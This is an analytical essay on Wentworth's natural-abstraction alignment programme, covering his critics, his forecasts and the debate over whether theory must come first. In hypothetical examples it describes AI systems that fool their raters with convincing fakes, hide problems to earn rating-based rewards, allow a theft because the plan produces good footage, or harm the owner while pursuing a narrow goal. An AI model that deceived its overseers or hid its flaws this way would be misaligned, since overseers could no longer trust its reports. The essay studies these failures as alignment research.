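Some critics doubt that a mind has a single place for a goal. A person can focus on a maths problem for ten minutes, but no small edit to their brain would make them devote their life to it, because habits, feelings and principles spread throughout the mind would soon reassert themselves. An AI might be similar, in which case researchers could retarget a short piece of planning without changing what the AI does in the long run.

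The theorem about translation supports only part of this plan. If the diamond is a natural latent for its owner, and the AI's model meets the theorem's conditions, then some function of the AI's variables gives the state of the diamond, so the owner's goal can be written in the AI's terms. But writing the goal this way doesn't make the AI act on it. The AI in the vault may already have all the information about the theft and still carry out the plan that allows it, because that plan leads to good footage.

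The theorem can also pick out the wrong thing, because it starts from parts of the world that someone has already chosen. If the parts are the feeds from two cameras, they share the scene they display, and a thief who hacks both cameras changes that scene without touching the diamond. If the parts are different pieces of the crystal, what they share includes the lattice, which a hacked camera can't alter. The theorem works equally well for either choice, though the owner cares about the crystal.

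### Alignment by default

This surgery may be unnecessary. If different minds converge on the same concepts, a network probably already has concepts close to whatever people want, and ordinary training might be enough to make it pursue them. Developers would reward good behaviour and fix problems as they appeared. Wentworth calls this *alignment by default* and gave it roughly a 10% chance of working.

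He expects the part about shared concepts to be right but has doubts about the rewards. His argument, which he borrows from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, is that human raters make systematic errors, so the concept that best predicts their ratings includes those errors.

For example, people might rate 1,000 attempts to guard the diamond and be deceived by a fake in ten of them. The concept "the diamond is in the vault" would then match 990 of the ratings, while "the raters will think the diamond is in the vault" would match all 1,000. Both concepts are natural, and a network that predicts people well is likely to have both, but training pushes it towards the second, which favours convincing fakes. Better abstractions don't prevent this, and might make it worse by giving the network a clearer concept of what the raters will think.

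The argument shows the direction of the pressure but not its strength. With ten errors in 1,000 ratings, a network might settle on the simpler concept and never switch. Even the Alignment Research Center sees little reason to expect that the human simulator would be easier to learn in small test cases like the one with the gliders. Repeated correction might also remove some of the errors. Wentworth replies that people can't correct a problem they don't notice, and that rewards based on ratings encourage an AI to hide its problems.

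The 10% is a personal guess, and others are more optimistic about current methods. *Returning to ARC* puts the chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20–30%. The two figures measure different things, because ARC's director includes methods that monitor or restrain an AI, and his estimate is about whether the methods could work in principle. He thinks developers may well apply them too carelessly to prevent disaster.

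### Love and humour

A diamond would still be a diamond without people, but much of what people value depends on them. A reader of Wentworth's 2025 update to the plan objects that concepts such as love, humour and perhaps consciousness depend on how human minds work, so they may be natural for people but much less natural for an AI. The reader adds that how people extend their values to new situations also depends on their kind of mind. An AI with the right concept of love today might therefore develop it in a direction that no human would.

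One reply is that people are part of the AI's environment. Even an AI that never laughs needs some concept of humour to predict which films people will enjoy, so it would plausibly have the concept. But a concept that exists to predict laughter may amount to "whatever makes people laugh", which also covers tickling and nitrous oxide. Humour differs from its outward signs just as the diamond differs from its image on camera, though humour has no equivalent of opening the vault to settle a doubtful case.

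Engineers could also try to build an AI whose mind works more like a human one, so that it forms these concepts for the same reasons people do. The AI would then be more likely to have the concepts, but engineers would still have to find them and make the AI care about them.

One could also point the AI at a description of human values instead of the values themselves, such as what people would want if they knew more and had reflected for longer. Alignment researchers call this *coherent extrapolated volition*. The AI wouldn't need its own sense of humour, but it would need to know what counts as reflecting well. The same reader doubts that an AI would learn this concept without being taught it, or that anyone would know how to direct a search towards it.

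The most practical reply is to give the AI a more modest goal. Guarding a diamond doesn't require a concept of love, and perhaps accepting correction, Wentworth's preferred target, doesn't either. But even a modest goal leaves out other things the owner cares about. An AI that cared only about the diamond could keep it safe by filling the vault with concrete while the owner was inside. To rule that out, we would have to tell the AI about the owner and what else she would mind losing.

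## Whether the theory has to come first

If a robot guard filled a test vault with concrete while a dummy owner was inside, its engineers would notice and add a rule against it. People improve most technology this way, by building something, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. Wentworth thinks this method will fail for the parts of alignment that matter most, and that researchers should put most of their effort into theory. His critics mostly accept that abstraction is important, but they doubt that anyone has to understand it first, or that his programme is on course to explain it.

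### The case for theory

In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth points out that the most successful engineering fields rest on solid theory. Electrical engineers have Maxwell's equations, and chemical engineers have the periodic table. Engineers can test a single beam or component and calculate what will happen when they combine many, so a new kind of bridge usually stands up the first time. Someone in 1600 who wanted a tower a mile high would have done better to study materials and how beams break than to build a slightly taller tower each year. For agents, we have probability theory and expected utility theory, but Wentworth thinks these have too many gaps to serve the same purpose.

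Wentworth makes an exception for software, which people rarely get right the first time, and he thinks AI is like software but worse. That is a reason to worry, but it also weakens the comparison, because programmers produce a great deal of useful software by testing and repairing it. AI has advanced in a similar way. By his account, researchers failed to write concepts into machines by hand, then succeeded by letting large-scale training find the concepts. But those researchers could easily measure their progress, because a better network got more answers right. Wentworth's case depends on alignment having no measure of success that is nearly as trustworthy.

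Repeated testing fixes only the problems somebody notices. Wentworth imagines a person who sincerely says they love something, rewards an AI for providing it, and takes years to realise it makes them miserable. If they missed the problem in the first ten rounds of feedback, they will probably miss it in the next ten.

A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose each round of testing has a 10% chance of exposing any given problem. Ten rounds would expose about 65% of the problems, and twenty about 88%. Now suppose instead that half the problems have a 20% chance per round and the other half have none, because nobody is measuring the right thing. The first round still exposes 10% on average, but ten rounds expose only about 45%, and twenty only about 49%.

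Developers will fix the visible half in the ordinary course of their work, so Wentworth concludes that people who want to improve humanity's chances should work on the rest. This seems right, but it doesn't settle how they should do it. He accepts that they could find new ways to detect problems, which ordinary testing could then deal with.

### Measuring the wrong thing

Wentworth also worries that measurements often mislead people who don't understand what they are measuring. In *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring*, he describes working at a start-up that compared different versions of its sign-up pages. He eventually discovered that slow servers at busy times were driving away far more people than any design change did. When the company swapped two screens, the swap put an extra screen in front of the slow step, which hid the delay better, but the result seemed to show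 which screen users cared about more.

He also retells the physicist Richard Feynman's story about an experimenter who wanted rats to go to the third door along from wherever they started. The rats kept going to the door where they had last found food. The experimenter repainted the doors, disguised the smell of the food and covered the corridor, but the rats could still tell which door it was. He finally found that they recognised it by the sound of the floor, and he prevented this by laying the corridor on sand.

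Neither discovery required a general theory. Wentworth found his mistake by reading server logs, and the rat experimenter found his by trying one control after another. In the essay, Wentworth advises measuring many things at once, preferably with instruments that record a lot of information. He thinks the microscope did more for vaccines than the trial of the first vaccine, since the next vaccine came almost a century later, from Pasteur's work with a microscope, and several more soon followed. By the same reasoning, he suggests that interpretability tools may be a major bottleneck in AI. One reader objects that the more things people measure, the more will match by chance.

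All this supports building better instruments at least as much as it supports theory. Wentworth answers that researchers can learn from experiments that they have chosen the wrong variables, but rarely which ones are right. In *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024), he goes further and claims that one can say roughly nothing useful about a network's representations without first describing the patterns in its environment. For Othello-GPT, though, the rules of the game were a sufficient description of the environment.

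His argument is stronger for new kinds of AI. In a discussion under the 2024 update, he worries that findings about current networks may not apply to future ones, even if the design changes little. For example, a much larger model might in effect simulate a whole society of people talking to each other, and its words would then relate very differently to their effects on the world. A theory that explained why a finding held in earlier networks would help researchers judge whether it still held in new ones.

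### The reviews of 2023

In March 2023, the alignment researchers Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long review of Wentworth's programme. They found it very plausible that abstraction matters for defining things like values, but less clear that a theory of it is necessary or even a good first step. They compared such a theory to measure theory, which makes probability rigorous, though people can do a lot of useful work on probability without it. They added that the analogy wasn't close enough to refute Wentworth.

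Wentworth replied that it shouldn't yet be clear to outsiders that a theory is necessary. He thinks people will see this only after they have spent a long time on the foundations of agency, failed repeatedly, and found each time that they needed a proper model of abstraction.

This concession is candid and may well describe how he reached his view, but it gives everyone else very little to check. People who work on these problems and don't conclude that abstraction is the obstacle may move to another field, so the ones who remain will tend to agree with him. His diagnosis would be more convincing if researchers from outside his circle tried the same problems and wrote down where they got stuck before they heard it.

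The reviewers also disagreed with him about interpretability. They argued that because people usually understand a network's inputs, researchers can test guesses about what its activations mean by working out how the network transforms those inputs. Wentworth answered that this had worked only for small, simple parts of networks, such as those that detect edges in pictures. The partial explanation of the Sokoban network has since weakened his reply, because planning is far more complicated than detecting an edge.

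They were most worried about the lack of experiments. Wentworth regards the convergence of different minds as an empirical question, and at three points in 2021 he had seemed optimistic about testing it soon, but almost two years after he announced the project there had been no major test. Wentworth pointed to his simple checks on digit-recognising networks, and added that the details he hadn't yet worked out made it hard to know whether an experiment was measuring the right thing.

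His problem is therefore circular, because he needs the theory to design the experiments and the experiments to test the theory. The makers of early thermometers solved a similar problem in small steps.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was harsher, even though he shared Wentworth's aim and had developed a similar idea. He questioned Wentworth throughout a journey of about 36 hours, and in a review later in 2023 he credited him with good intuitions but called his technical ideas oversold and underwhelming.

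One of his examples concerns Wentworth's claim that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents, because a market will pass up certain gains. Suppose Alice and Bob must both agree to any deal. Alice refuses a deal that would cost her $1 and gain Bob $3, and Bob then refuses one that would cost him $1 and gain Alice $3. If they had accepted both, each would be $2 better off. Soares pointed out that capable traders would see this and accept both, or would agree in advance to share the gains. Wentworth seemed to change his mind when Soares put it to him this way.

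Soares objected mainly that a central theorem in the work on abstraction applied only to infinitely many variables. He wanted to know what it implied about the concept of a window, but the world contains only finitely many windows. He thought someone could probably repair the theorem, and he admitted he hadn't managed to understand all the mathematics.

Chan, Lang and Jenner had raised the same problem, and Wentworth had agreed. Wentworth and Lorell largely fixed it by the end of 2023 with natural latents, which work for finite systems. But the false theorem they published in 2025 suggests that Soares was right to want more careful checking.

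### Too few examples

One reader of *The Plan − 2025 Update* thinks Wentworth and Lorell are jumping from a few particular cases straight to the most general principles, a mistake Francis Bacon criticised four centuries ago. This reader would rather study particular words in great detail, then similar words, and generalise slowly. Another reader compares the search for a formula for good concepts to the search for a formula for a strong economy. Many ideas go into a strong economy, and perhaps no single theory contains them all.

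Wentworth and Lorell do check their ideas against examples. In the 2023 version of the plan, Wentworth lists four ways to simulate a solid object:

- as connected particles that move around
- as a fixed grid of cells that light up wherever part of the object is
- as connected particles that the program sometimes replaces with a new set
- as a grid whose cells themselves move and change shape

This is a good test of whether an abstraction belongs to the object or to the description, since a successful theory should find the same object in all four descriptions. But all four describe one kind of thing, so the test can't show whether the mathematics that picks out a solid object would also work for friendship, honesty or agency. Chan, Lang and Jenner had a related doubt, because "agency" and "optimiser" seemed to them more like mathematical concepts than like physical ones such as "tree".

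### The forecasts and what happened

Wentworth has published a forecast or a progress report nearly every year, which makes it unusually easy to compare his expectations with events.

| Date | What he expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions, ready to demonstrate by mid-2022 | He didn't have them by the end of 2022 |
| 2021 | A workable paradigm, meaning a clear set of questions and tools, in about five years | Four years later, he and Lorell were still looking for the next step in the theory |
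| 2021 | A better than 50% chance that the plan would work in time | In 2024 he put the chance of a good outcome below 50% |
| 2022 | A 40% chance that the field would soon converge on decoding the internal language of networks | By the end of 2024 he had largely given up hope of a field-wide paradigm |
| 2023 | Perhaps a simple product based on an image-generating network | The project failed after three to four months |

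He later said that his private estimate in 2021 was more optimistic than the published one. He expected the whole plan to take about eight years, with three for the core ideas about agency and five for making them work in practice. Abstraction was supposed to be the first of those ideas. At the end of 2025, he and Lorell called the search for the next step after natural latents "wide open".

At the end of 2022 he was still fairly cheerful. Theoretical work had gone faster than he expected and practical work slightly slower. He noted that this can be a sign that a theory is becoming detached from reality, but he thought the difference was too small to worry about.

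The practical work then went badly. In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and Lorell tried to build an image editor by finding natural latents inside an image-generating network and letting users change them, for instance to move one person's head. They took the quickest route at every step, reasoning that they would learn something even if they failed. *The Plan − 2024 Update* reports that they learned very little, and Wentworth calls the project "a pretty major mistake". They also spent several weeks applying the theory to fluid flow, without notable results.

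When a reader asked how this fitted with an earlier experiment on images that had seemed to go well, Wentworth said the two were about equally successful. Much of the earlier experiment's apparent success came from a low standard. It used a small network trained on handwritten digits, and he was content if it could "move any stuff in any natural way at all".

In 2024 the two researchers estimated that they would have to become three to four times as productive to feel basically on track. Wentworth thought such an increase was plausible, because working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive. But if they were assuming they had ten years, the estimate implies that the work would take thirty or forty at their current pace.

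The theory may still be necessary, since a real bottleneck can be very hard to clear. But this evidence counts against a further claim in *The Plan*, that even partial progress on fundamental understanding is worth far more than extra effort on anything else. Four years of partial progress led to better theorems, but not to the powerful interpretability tools that Wentworth expected along the way. Meanwhile, researchers without a general theory found representations of the board in Othello-GPT and of the plan in the Sokoban network. The comparison is a little unfair, because many more people work on interpretability than on Wentworth's team of two.

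### How much time is left

In 2021, Wentworth's median guess was that human-level AI was 10 to 15 years away. He said he would change strategy substantially only when about 18 to 24 months remained, and he repeated this in 2023. He thought assembling the best available alignment scheme would take less than a year, and he doubled that to allow for delays and some testing. Until then, he would keep improving the understanding that the scheme would depend on. But he wanted somebody else to be working on such a scheme at any given time, in case human-level AI arrived early.

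By the end of 2024 he saw two main possibilities. If the new reasoning models were as important as their admirers thought, AI might be able to improve itself without human help in two to three years. If not, he expected to have about ten years, with a slump in AI within the next year or so. He leaned towards the slower possibility, but the slump had not come by October 2026. The two to three years in the faster possibility end between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027.

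Some 2026 forecasts put automated AI research in 2027 or 2028. Counting from October 2026, Wentworth's 18 to 24 months end between April and October 2028. If those forecasts are right and automated research is the deadline, it is time to change strategy, or nearly time.

It is less clear what to change to. In 2021, Wentworth said that if he learned the deadline was two years away, he would spend a few more months on his algorithms for extracting abstractions and then apply them to interpretability. Those algorithms still don't work well enough for this. In the 2025 update, he plans to stay with foundational work "until very late in the game" even if time is short. He accepts that AI would then have to do some of the research, but he expects progress to depend mainly on whether people understand the subject well enough to tell real advances from convincing rubbish.

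He compares people who delegate alignment research to the client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. Hiring a better expert won't help much, because the main problem is that the client doesn't understand their own request.

How far this applies depends on how hard the work is to check. A computer can verify a proof written out in full formal detail, and such a check would probably have exposed the error in the 2025 theorem. But a computer can't verify that a definition captures what people mean by a concept, or that an experiment measured what its designer had in mind. More understanding would help most with these judgements. How much it would help depends on how much two people can add in a couple of years, since a theory that is decades from completion can help only through the parts that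 exist by then.

In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated researchers (AI systems that do research themselves) had mitigated ten alignment failures. This is evidence against the strong view that AI can do no useful alignment research until people have the right theory. It also makes Wentworth's claim about the value of extra effort harder to defend, because automated researchers could make practical work much cheaper.

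It mostly doesn't address the harder cases. People can call a failure mitigated only if somebody has identified it and chosen a way to measure it, and Wentworth would expect ordinary testing to work on such failures. In the earlier example with invented numbers, automated researchers might run a thousand rounds and fix the visible half of the problems within days, but they would never get to the other half. They could also improve a measure without fixing the problem behind it, as the start-up did when it swapped its screens.

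A tougher trial would give automated researchers a set of networks, some with hidden flaws, and no description of what to look for. They would have to find the flaws and give good reasons for concluding that the other networks had none. If they could do this for kinds of flaw that nobody had studied before, it would be much harder to argue that the theory has to come first.
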